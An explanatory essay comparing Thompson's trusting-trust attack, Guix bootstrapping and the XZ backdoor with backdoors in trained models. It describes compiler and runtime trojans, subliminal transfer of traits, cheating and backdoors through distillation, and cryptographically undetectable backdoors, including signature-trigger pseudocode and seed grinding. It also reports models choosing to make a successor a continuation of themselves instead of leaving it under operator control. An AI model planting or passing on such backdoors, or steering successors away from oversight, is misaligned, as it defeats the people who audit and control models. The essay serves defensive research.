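Something has to compile the first compiler, so people must accept some binary without building it from source. This binary is called the bootstrap seed. Guix, a Linux distribution from the GNU project, used to start from about 250 MB of binaries, including GCC, the standard C library, a command shell and the Guile interpreter. These were nearly impossible to inspect. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) reports that more than 22,000 Guix packages are now built starting from a 357-byte program.

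The program is called hex0. It reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file, ignores any comments and writes out the corresponding bytes. Its own source is a file of the same kind, with lines like this one:

`58 # POP_EAX ; Get the number of arguments`

The digits 58 are a single processor instruction, and the rest is a note. Removing the notes and converting the digits gives exactly the 357-byte binary, so Guix treats the binary as source. A patient reader with a processor manual could check every instruction.

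The remaining steps are these:

1. hex0 builds hex1, and a series of small tools follows, each built with the ones before it. They lead from raw digits to assembly language and then to M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C.
2. M2-Planet compiles Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes interprets the language Scheme and comes with a C compiler written in Scheme.
3. That compiler builds TinyCC, a small C compiler.
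4. TinyCC makes it possible to build old GNU tools, among them GCC 2.95.3, and these lead to GCC 4.9.4 and the rest of the system.

The old versions are necessary because newer ones are harder to start from. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018.

Because each tool is built from readable source, a self-copying backdoor has no inherited compiler to hide in. Guix's developers call the trusting-trust attack "only a symptom of an incomplete or missing bootstrap story". That is a little too strong, because the chain still runs on software and hardware that it did not build. A Guile binary of about 25 MiB launches the first builds and is "taken for granted" for now, according to GNU's manual for Mes. A corrupt copy could in principle alter the output of a step, although it would have to recognise which program it was building,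 as Thompson's compiler did. Guix's developers also list the Linux kernel as work still to be done. Thompson had already suggested that a backdoor could be hidden below the kernel, in the processor's microcode.

### The XZ backdoor

Neither rebuilding nor bootstrapping can show that the declared source is the source people reviewed. A backdoor discovered in 2024 in XZ Utils, a compression library that almost all Linux distributions use, let an attacker run code on other people's machines. Sharma and colleagues report that the malicious code was in the official release archives, the packaged source that distributions download, but not in the project's git repository, where developers record and review changes. Two people who built the same archive with the same tools would have got the same backdoor.

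Sharma and colleagues say that reproducible builds can prevent attacks like this, because an archive newly generated from the repository would differ from the published one. This works only if somebody generates that archive and compares the two, but an ordinary package rebuild starts from the published archive.

Giraud (2026), in a Debian news notice, reports that Lucas Nussbaum has announced debaudit, a service that complements work on reproducible builds. According to Phoronix's *debaudit Announced As Debian Source Package Auditor*, it checks Debian's copy of a source archive against the original developers' release and against an archive made from the repository. A mismatch does not prove an attack, since some projects add generated files when they prepare a release. And if the attacker had put the code in the repository itself, the archives would match.

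### Years of work

The Reproducible Builds project began with Debian in 2014, and Debian's rule making reproducibility a condition of entry for packages took effect in May 2026. By 2021, more than 95% of the packages built reproducibly in tests. Nesbitt puts the figure for Debian 13 at about 96%, so the rate has hardly changed, although the collection has grown. New packages and updates keep introducing faults. Lamb (2026), a developer on the project, submitted at least 19 patches for individual packages in May 2026 and more than 11 others in July.

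Other distributions, including Arch Linux, NixOS and FreeBSD, joined later, and contributors have held summits in most years since 2015. Outside this community, the method has a reputation for being impractical. Malka and colleagues cite a study that interviewed 24 experts, who blamed the workload, a lack of support from organisations and poor communication with the software's original developers.

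Guix's bootstrap took a small group several years, with funding from the Dutch foundation NLnet. The last reduction, which brought the seed down to 357 bytes, took three years. In 2017 two people were working on bootstrapping, and by 2023 about 100 were in the community's chat channel. The chain at first worked only on x86 processors. Extending it to RISC-V, a newer processor design, was difficult because the first version of GCC to support RISC-V needs a C++ compiler to build. One developer had to add that support to GCC 4.6.5, an older version that can be built without one. Guix's developers say that the GNU tools already had much of this in the early 1990s, and that programmers had since forgotten how to do it.

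## What would the same attack look like on a trained model?

A trained model can inherit a backdoor from the software that trains it or prepares it to run, which an attacker can corrupt much as Thompson corrupted a C compiler. Researchers have built working examples of infected software, but these do not copy themselves. A model can also inherit a backdoor from an older model, because developers use models to write training data, mark answers and write code for the next one. This is closer to Thompson's attack because the older model, like his compiler, helps to build its own replacement, but the evidence for it is more mixed.

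### A backdoor added after training

A finished model consists of its weights and a description of the calculations that use them. To make it run quickly on a particular phone or graphics chip, developers often pass it through a machine-learning compiler, which translates the description into machine code for that chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) studied what an attacker who controls this compiler could do. They modified TVM, a compiler widely used in industry, so that it adds a backdoor while it rearranges the model's calculations. The training data and the weights that go into the compiler are both clean.

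The compiled models behaved as before on ordinary inputs, but gave the attacker's chosen answer every time the trigger was present. In one example, an image model labels a photograph as a tabby cat, but as a lion once the attacker has added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. In another, a filter for harmful text lets a harmful message through when the trigger is present.

Clifford and colleagues put the image trigger at 300 bits, which means 2^300 possible patterns, far too many for a tester to try. Their text trigger has 22 bits and never occurs in Wikipedia. They consider it too hard to search for, even for a defender who knows what style of trigger to expect, but that claim looks too strong. A tester making a thousand attempts a second would get through all 2^22 possibilities, about 4.2 million, in 70 minutes.

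*ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by the same researchers on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, links the attack to Thompson's lecture. It notes that the compiler first has to recognise what sort of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model. Thompson's compiler had to recognise `login` in the same way.

In other respects ImpNet is more like XcodeGhost. The models that an infected TVM produces do not build the next TVM, so anyone who compiles the same weights with a clean compiler gets a clean result. But an ordinary compiler builds the machine-learning compiler. If the ordinary compiler had Thompson's modification, it could in principle copy that modification into its own new versions and put an ImpNet-style backdoor into every new release of the machine-learning compiler.

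### A Trojan in the training software

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) attacks a model at an earlier stage, during training. It targets the runtime, the software that carries out the model's calculations on the chip. Chips vary too much for any runtime to support them all by itself, so runtimes such as ONNX Runtime accept extensions from outside developers. These extensions work directly on the numbers in memory. (A)iSpy is a malicious extension that a developer might install to speed up training. It reads the numbers as they pass through and changes some of them.

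The researchers used the extension to make data poisoning work with far fewer corrupted images. An attacker usually has to corrupt 5% to 10% of the training images, but a contributor to an open dataset typically controls less than 0.1%. The extension detects the attacker's marked image during training and strengthens its effect on the weights. With this help, a single poisoned image gave the attacker a success rate above 97% on three standard image datasets. In a second attack, the extension hid the run's confidential settings, such as the size of each correction, in the released weights or in the model's answers. An accomplice recovered them without error for all 19 combinations of model and data tested.

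Five commercial and open-source malware scanners did not flag the extension. Rahaman and colleagues add that package signing and reproducible builds do not help, because they authenticate the package a developer installed but do not check what it does when it runs. Their claim is true only if the malicious code is in the declared source.

ImpNet and (A)iSpy escape different checks:

| Check | ImpNet | (A)iSpy's poisoning attack |
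|---|---|---|
| Reading the training data | Finds nothing, because the data are clean | Has to find one marked image among many thousands |
| Scanning the weights | Finds nothing, because the weights are clean | Could find the backdoor, but the scanners that Rahaman and colleagues tried missed it |
| Repeating the training run on clean software | Gives the same weights, so raises no alarm | Gives different weights, which is evidence only if honest runs agree |
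| Rebuilding the infected tool from its source | Exposes a tampered copy but not malicious source | Exposes a tampered copy but not malicious source |

Rahaman and colleagues got their poisoning result with image classifiers, which are much smaller than current language models. An extension's access also varies by runtime. It is widest in ONNX Runtime's training mode, whereas an extension to TensorRT, which runs finished models, can access only the inputs to its own operation.

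### When a model does the compiler's work

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers far more than training code, but it makes the question practical, because an earlier Claude wrote some of the tools that produce the next one.

If a model wrote a backdoor into its successor's training script, a reviewer could find it in the source code, although reviewers who face large amounts of machine-written code may not look closely. A model can also influence its successor by writing training examples for it or grading its answers. These routes are harder to audit because the influence can pass through material that looks harmless.

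Most experiments on this use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then drawing one. A student can learn from the teacher in several ways:

- From sampled text. It sees only the tokens that the teacher drew, as any reader would.
- From output probabilities. It also sees how likely the teacher thought the alternatives were. If the teacher wrote "412", the student might learn that "415" had been nearly as likely. Each example therefore carries much more information.
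- By on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token of them. This is closer to marking homework than to setting an example.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

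1. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on about 10,000 of the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student names the teacher's animal more often. In experiments with wolves by Nief and colleagues, an open model from the Qwen family mentioned a wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. Once trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). With a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT in both training and testing, the rate reached 97.9%.

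A toy model suggests how this can happen. Suppose a model uses one weight, w, for two jobs. It outputs 2w when it continues a sequence, and its score for the word "owl" is 3w. The base model has w = 1, so these values are 2 and 3. Somebody trains a teacher to favour owls, which raises w to 1.5 and the values to 3 and 4.5. A student starts from the base model and learns only to match the teacher on sequences, which means outputting 3 instead of 2. It can do so only by raising w to 1.5, which also raises its owl score to 4.5. If the model instead used one weight for sequences and another for owls, learning to match the teacher's sequences would change the first weight but would not change the owl score.

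Real models don't divide their work this neatly, but Cloud and colleagues proved something similar. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot move the student further from the teacher's goal. Consistent with this, the preference for owls in their experiments passed between models that shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

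Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit with a skill. Their teacher was good at counting letters, and training a student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8% when both had the same base model. With a student from another family, Nemotron, accuracy stayed at about 9%. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

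The same researchers also transferred a tendency to cheat. They made a teacher model cheat at a chess game it could win only by tampering with the game, then trained student models on the teacher's number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of their games, compared with 10.9% for the model without this training.

Researchers disagree about what the effect requires. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when tested without the prompt used in training.

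*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts much of this. In experiments on base models, which have had no chat training, the study found that the effect needs neither LoRA nor shared starting weights, and that teacher and student can differ in size and architecture. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) defends the older view that teacher and student must start from the same weights. It reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which suggests that the signal does not lie in the meaning. But it allows that models might develop similar internal structures by training on similar data, which could partly reconcile the two papers.

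The attack is clearly easiest when the teacher and student share a base model. Using an unrelated teacher with a different base is a weaker defence than the first experiments suggested.

### Do backdoors pass as well?

A backdoor should be harder to pass on than a preference. The student has to acquire both the behaviour and the condition for it, and the teacher's ordinary output may reveal neither. Four groups tested this in 2026, with these results:

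| Work | What the student learned from | Training prompts with the trigger | Triggered behaviour in the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | 4.5 million sampled number sequences | None | 17.0% at its peak, 8.5% at the end |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Probabilities on 90,000 number sequences | None | 23.5% |
| Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* | Sampled numbers or ordinary text | None | 0% to 3% |
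| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities on number prompts | None | 2% to 9% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Probabilities on ordinary prompts | None | 19% to 85.5% |
| Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* | Sampled text | 2% | 56.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | Probabilities on fixed text | 2% | 53.3% to 61.7% |
| Fu and colleagues | On-policy distillation | 2% | 89.2% |
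| Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?* | Sampled text and probabilities | 5% | 16% to 97% |

The teachers themselves showed the triggered behaviour in at least 85% of cases, and usually in more than 95%.

Dubiński and colleagues trained their teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The students were trained only on numbers, yet they sometimes answered in French after a woman's name and never after a man's. They also responded to names absent from the teacher's training data. The rate for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. With sampled text, the student needed 50 times as much data, and the French appeared only after about 3.4 million examples. That run used a differently made teacher, so the comparison is not exact.

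Mansurov and colleagues found that almost none of the backdoor passed from teacher to student through sampled text. The teachers refused at least 99% of requests containing the trigger, but the students' refusal rates stayed within 1.5 points of the base models' in all but one case, where the rate rose from 0% to 3%. Training on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary prompts transferred much more of it, although the students never saw the complete trigger. These figures are for the most successful of four triggers, which the researchers built from words common in the training prompts. This probably helped, because the students had seen the words separately.

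General knowledge passed from teacher to student more easily in their experiments. They trained teachers on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and every student improved on it after learning only from numbers sampled from its teacher. However, part of the gain did not come from the teacher's extra knowledge. In a control with the smallest student, an ordinary teacher's numbers raised the score by 2.0 points and the specially trained teacher's numbers raised it by 3.5, a difference of three answers on the 198-question test.

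Fu and colleagues report 56.7% for sampled text, compared with Mansurov's 0% to 3%. Most of the gap comes from the trigger, which appeared in 2% of Fu's training prompts. The teacher answered those prompts with the behaviour its makers had planted, so in effect the student learned from poisoned examples in the usual way.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead. Fu and colleagues removed every harmful answer that the student produced, and the backdoor still passed. When they averaged the teacher's probabilities for matching prompts with and without the trigger, the backdoor almost disappeared, so those probabilities must have carried it. The 89.2% figure has a margin of 8.8 points, and the students also misbehaved on 15.8% of ordinary prompts, a rate that varied widely between runs. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) reports that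 the backdoor passes faster if the student matches the teacher's probabilities for several likely tokens instead of one sampled token at a time.

Sumit and colleagues tested how much of this the students inherit from the teacher. They trained some students without a teacher on the same prompts, using a fixed refusal for the 150 prompts that contained the trigger and human-written answers for the rest. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, these students learned the backdoor nearly as well as the distilled students in the Llama and Gemma families, but a smaller Qwen student did not learn it without its teacher. When the trigger came at a random place, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor better with a teacher, while the backdoor barely passed to the Qwen student.

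The students' backdoors also differed from their teachers'. Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end of the prompt refused after almost any odd two-letter string. Their students refused 95% of the time after the right string but only 44% of the time after wrong ones. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in the prompt, but students that had learned it at the end responded to it only there. An auditor who knew the teacher's trigger could put it in the wrong place when testing a student and conclude that the student had no backdoor.

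### Is it self-reproduction?

Thompson's compiler had to recognise its targets, keep working when the source code around it changed, and build every new version of the compiler. Passive inheritance, in which a teacher model passes on a trait without doing anything in particular to pass it on, only partly meets these conditions.

An attack on a trained model would not have to recognise anything. The second block of code in Thompson's compiler has to recognise the compiler's source, so renaming a variable there could stop the attack from spreading. A teacher model that loves owls has no such code, and it leaves traces of that trait in all its number sequences, whatever the developer wants them for. This helps an attacker, because developers can't stop the trait from spreading with a similar small edit.

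The attack is much less able to survive changes in a trained model than in a compiler. Switching to a new base model can stop it, and so can paraphrasing the training data. Thompson's payload was either copied whole or caused an error that somebody might notice, whereas a model's trait can fade without anything appearing to break.

The infection also ends if a developer trains one generation without output from an infected model, just as one build by a clean compiler ended the compiler attack. It is hard to confirm that a generation was trained this way, because developers use text from many models and often don't know which ones wrote it.

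### Ten generations

Losses compound over generations. If each generation passes the trait to the next with probability r, the chance that it survives n generations is r^n. After ten generations, that chance is about 0.90 for r = 0.99, 0.35 for r = 0.9, and 0.001 for r = 0.5. For Thompson's compiler, r is 1 until somebody brings in a clean compiler.

The calculation assumes that:

- r is the same at every step;
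- what happens at one step does not affect the others;
- each model gets the trait only from its immediate predecessor;
- the trait is either present or absent;
- nobody looks for the trait, removes it or strengthens it.

Real inheritance violates at least two of these, because traits come in degrees and the loss varies from step to step. In Dubiński's experiment with French, the teachers showed the backdoor 95.5% of the time and their students 23.5%. If each later step also cut the rate by about three quarters, it would fall to about 6% and then 1%. Nobody knows whether it would, because the experiment covered only one generation.

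In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran ten generations. They trained a Qwen model to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on its number sequences, then trained another copy on that copy's numbers, and so on, in three separate lines. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one generation and to 21.1% after ten. If every generation had lost the same proportion as the first, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3%. Instead, models in the early generations kept an average of 86% of their predecessor's rate, and later ones kept 93%.

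The trait probably weakened most at the first step because the training material changed. The original teachers learned from text about owls, and every later model learned from numbers. Vo and colleagues don't know whether the trait would eventually die out or settle at a low level.

The researchers' setup favoured the trait's survival, since the trait was strong and harmless and every generation restarted from the same base model. They had also picked two of the three lines because those teachers' output passed the number filter well. Whether a teacher's output passes depends largely on chance. Of eight teachers that differed only in their random seed, two answered mostly in words, and the filter removed about 98% of what they wrote. The researchers continued one line from such a teacher, and the preference for owls did not pass on.

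They also found that a trait can persist in a model's internal activity after it disappears from the model's answers. With the standard system prompt removed, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the original teachers'. The researchers then calculated the difference in internal activity between a tenth-generation model and an untouched base model, and added it to the base model's activity. The base model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, again with no system prompt. Whether a model that no longer mentions owls can still pass the trait on remains untested. If it can, a developer who tests each generation's behaviour could declare a lineage clean too early.

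### A model that acts to pass its loyalty on

Dubiński and colleagues study backdoors partly because they are concerned about secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model behaves well except when it can quietly promote a particular agenda, such as the interests of one person or government. The researchers tested simpler stand-ins because secret loyalties are hard to produce and measure reliably.

A loyalty that passed on only by accident would face all the losses described above. It would be conditional, like a backdoor, and conditional behaviour passes poorly through sampled text. A model that deliberately passed on its loyalty would be more worrying. It could choose training examples that favour the same loyalty, and it might not need many, since 150 examples were enough to give Sumit's Llama and Gemma students a backdoor without any teacher. It could also test its successor and try again if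 the loyalty had not taken hold, which would push r towards 1. Such a model would be a real counterpart to the second block in Thompson's compiler, because it would recognise when it was building its replacement and insert its own addition.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some evidence about whether models would choose to do this. Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. Some versions learned that they were their weights or the running program, and others that they were their model family, their goal or their preferences. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then described a situation in which the model had built a more capable successor, and asked it to choose the successor's configuration.

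The original models left the successor under the operator's control in 96% of answers and made it a continuation of themselves in the other 4%. Versions that identified with their model family, goal or preferences made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. Versions that identified with their weights or the running program, which a successor could not share, did so in 10% or 11%.

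These were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and another language model scored them. Each version came from a single training run. The answers also depended heavily on the options. In a different scenario, where no option put the operator in charge, even the original models chose a successor with their own preferences 98% of the time. The models had learned statements about identity, not loyalty to an outside person.

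None of these experiments showed a model with real control over a successor's training planting a loyalty in it, and none followed a harmful backdoor through more than one generation. Fu's results show that a teacher can pass on most of a backdoor in one step under favourable conditions, and Vo's show that a harmless preference can last for ten steps. An attack like Thompson's would need a harmful backdoor that transfers this well, lasts for many generations in the same lineage, and survives each change of base model.

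## Can weights or training data be cleared by inspection?

The defences for software all rely on something a person can read, such as source code or Guix's 357-byte starting program. A trained model would have an equivalent if an auditor could read its weights or training data and rule out a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible examination of the weights can do this for some kinds of model, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Nobody has proved the same for training data, but experiments show that a small amount of poisoned text in a very large collection can be enough to plant a backdoor.

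### Hiding a backdoor from tests

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the amount requested, guarantees approval. The company then sells these changes to applicants.

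In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key, and the second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell these models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. It is "black-box" undetectable if this holds for a tester who can only try inputs and see the answers, and "white-box" undetectable if it holds even for someone who has all the weights.

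Their black-box backdoor uses a digital signature. The attacker keeps the private key and puts the public key in the model, which treats part of every input as a possible signature:

```
model(w, y, s):
    if s is a valid signature of (w, y):
        give the answer that y asks for
    else:
        answer as the original model would
```

To get a loan approved, the attacker sets y to "approve", signs the application and writes the signature into the digits reserved for s. A tester who lacks the private key cannot forge a signature, so the extra code never runs during testing. A long search would find ImpNet's 22-bit trigger, but not this one. Seeing other people's successful applications doesn't help the tester either, because each signature is valid only for its own application.

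The construction works on any model whose inputs have room for a signature. It assumes only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), which most modern cryptography also assumes. The backdoor is hidden from anyone who only tests the model, but someone who looks inside may notice that part of it checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues could not prove that an attacker can disguise this part.

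### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Their white-box backdoor applies to a much narrower class of models, which use a method called random Fourier features. These have one hidden layer. Each unit in it multiplies the input x by a list of random numbers g, adds a random shift b and takes a cosine. Training leaves these random numbers alone and sets only the final weights w, which combine the units into a yes or no:

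answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ from the normal distribution. The attacker chooses a secret key k, a list of numbers as long as the input, and then draws each gᵢ from a distribution that looks normal but in which gᵢ·k is always almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum of the cosines then changes sign too, whatever weights training produced.

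A model with two units shows this. Let k be (1, 0), let both shifts be zero and let both final weights be 1.

| | Input (0.2, 1) | Input plus key (1.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit with g = (1.5, 0.3) | cos(2π × 0.6) = −0.81 | cos(2π × 2.1) = 0.81 |
| Unit with g = (−0.5, 0.9) | cos(2π × 0.8) = 0.31 | cos(2π × 0.3) = −0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Answer | No | Yes |

In this tiny model a suspicious reader might notice that 1.5 and −0.5 are both halfway between whole numbers. In a large one, the pattern appears only when someone combines many of the numbers in the right secret proportions. Finding the pattern, or even telling that it exists, would mean solving continuous learning with errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers base encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on these lattice problems.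 The proof assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems has no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. It also assumes that the model's sum is never too close to zero, because otherwise the key might fail to flip the result.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. It relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

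The random-features backdoor has two weaknesses. First, the key is the same for every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other and use the backdoor himself. Second, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even more effectively. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports this and credits the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The 2022 proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but the key gives its owner less power than it seemed to.

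### A correct run with tampered randomness

A trainer can plant the random-features backdoor by running the prescribed algorithm on the client's unaltered data and tampering only with the numbers that are supposed to be random.

This matters for provenance because many checks on training test whether the trainer followed the declared procedure. A computer can produce a cryptographic proof that it performed a calculation correctly, but such a proof would be valid here even though the model had a backdoor. Rerunning the training with the same random starting numbers would also give the same weights, so the model would have correspondence, but the backdoor would be in one of its declared inputs. Publishing those numbers doesn't help, because no efficient test distinguishes them from properly generated ones.

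The remedy is randomness that the trainer cannot choose. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to get it:

- the client supplies the random numbers;
- the trainer proves that he sampled them properly;
- several servers generate them together by a "coin-flipping" protocol, which works if at least one server is honest.

In a simple protocol of this kind, each server picks a secret random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the servers reveal their numbers and add them up, wrapping around at a fixed maximum. The hashes stop anyone from changing a number after seeing the others, so one honest server makes the total unpredictable. A dishonest server can still wait until last, work out the total and refuse to reveal its number if the result is unfavorable, which gives it another try if the servers start again.

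A published seed gives weaker protection. A trainer who must use a standard random-number generator cannot write in the backdoored numbers directly and has to look for a seed that produces them. For a key fixed in advance, about one unit in ten would by chance land within 0.05 of the halfway point. In a model with 1,000 units, only about one seed in 10^1000 would put all of them there, so searching for one is hopeless.

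A trainer can achieve smaller aims by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that gives the result he wants. If an honestly chosen seed would produce some result with probability p, a trainer who tries N seeds gets it with probability at most N × p. Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants, and which ones it refuses depends on the seed. A trainer would need about ten tries to make it refuse one particular good applicant, such as a rival, and about 10^20 to make it refuse 20 unconnected ones at once. For a very large model, each try may require a full training run, but the trainer can reject a seed early if he can tell from the starting weights whether it will give the result he wants, and short fine-tuning runs take little compute to repeat.

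Other free choices can serve as seeds too. The trainer could add a space to one document, change the order of the data or alter the sixth decimal place of a setting. Computing the seed from a hash of the training data would not prevent this, because every trivial edit would give a new seed. It is safer to publish hashes of the code, data and settings first, then draw the seed from a source that nobody involved controls.

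Even perfect randomness protects the client only when the client specifies everything else. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client who is paying for expertise as well as computing power is much harder to protect, because the trainer then also chooses the method.

### Deeper networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa extended the idea to networks with many layers. Their key makes the model process two different inputs almost identically, which could let one image pass for another. The attacker picks a list z of +1s and −1s, one for each input number, then draws the first layer's weights at random from those that give almost zero when multiplied by z. Adding z to an input then barely changes what the rest of the network receives. Only the first layer's random numbers differ from those of an honest run.

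Most backdoors of this sort can be detected in principle, but doing so would take too long. Here, backdoored and clean networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would give a tester little advantage in telling them apart. That advantage shrinks roughly with √(m/n), where n is the number of inputs to the first layer and m is the smaller number of outputs. In the researchers' demonstration, on small pictures of clothing, n was 784 and m was 256, which gives a square root of 0.57. That is too large for a strong guarantee, and the researchers leave a precise estimate for future work.

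Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard the key is to find. In a layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted key gave a product of about 1.6 × 10^-10, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. The statistical guarantee does not hold for a key this strong, but they think it plausible that detection would still take too long to be practical.

A trainer could also use such a key honestly. He could reveal z to prove that he trained the model, because nobody else could have found z.

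| Construction | Models covered | Who cannot detect it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any model with long enough inputs | Testers who see only answers | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of fixed random cosine units | Anyone without enormous computing power, even with the weights and data | Lattice problems are hard |
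| Random ReLU (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One hidden layer of fixed random ReLU units | The same | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Planted first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks with whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and later layers that roughly preserve distances | Anyone at all, up to a small advantage | None for hiding the key, and hard lattice problems for stopping others from finding one as good |

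Several groups have tried to extend this work to more realistic models. Kalavasis and colleagues planted backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it functions. Bogdanov and colleagues call this far from practical and note that even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled circuits. Draguns and colleagues built language-model backdoors that nobody can trigger without the key, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), these are not fully undetectable to someone with the weights.

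The 2022 white-box proofs compare a model with a known random distribution. That distribution is available for a fixed random layer but not for weights that training has changed. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies this as a structural limit and considers image classifiers with many trained layers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports that parts of the original construction are harder to build in practice than the theory suggests.

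The theorems rule out an inspection method that would work for every kind of model, but there is no proof that an ordinary language model, trained throughout in the usual way, can carry a backdoor that is invisible in its weights. Zingg and colleagues report that existing detectors catch many poisoned models, although they often fail when the bad behaviour needs no trigger. Inspection can therefore reveal a backdoor but cannot show that a model has none.

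### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that removes backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing your hands without checking for germs first. The defence is based on an old technique for correcting a faulty program.

Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a few sums that an attacker has chosen, perhaps including 20 + 30. The user can pick a random number, such as 7, ask for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then ask for the sum of the two answers, 27 + 23. The attacker could not know which number she would pick, so he is unlikely to have spoiled these questions. If she repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error is very unlikely.

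The trick works because addition has a regular structure that links each answer to many others. The researchers prove similar results for tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. For a linear formula, their method picks two random points on a line through the input in question, runs the model on both, and fits a line to the outputs to estimate the answer. It needs no new training data, but it can multiply the model's small errors by roughly the number of input variables.

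These proofs assume only that the model is accurate on average, which the user can test, and that the correct answers have the right structure. If the answers lack that structure, the protection may fail. Nobody has shown that the best next word in a sentence has any such structure, so for language models this is still a research idea.

A simpler defence adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this removes backdoors that need only small changes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

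### How little poisoned data is enough

If nobody can clear the weights, an auditor might try to clear the data that produced them. How hard this is depends partly on how much bad data an attacker needs. In earlier studies of language models, researchers had assumed that the attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on text that included malicious documents. They matched the amount of text to each model's size, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion. The number of poisoned documents needed for a successful attack stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern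 when they poisoned fine-tuning data. In smaller experiments, they also varied the ratio of poisoned to clean text and how the poisoned documents were spread through training.

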